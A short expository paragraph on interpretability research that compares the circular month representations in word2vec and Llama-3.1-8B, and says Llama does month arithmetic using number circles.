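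Two systems can represent the months in the same clear shape without being able to do the same things. Word2vec and Llama-3.1-8B both arrange the months in a circle. Word2vec only assigns vectors to words, so it cannot work out which month comes four months after January. Llama-3.1-8B can answer such questions, but it does the addition with number circles instead of the month circle. A structure that comes simply from word counts can still be useful, because a model can calculate with it.
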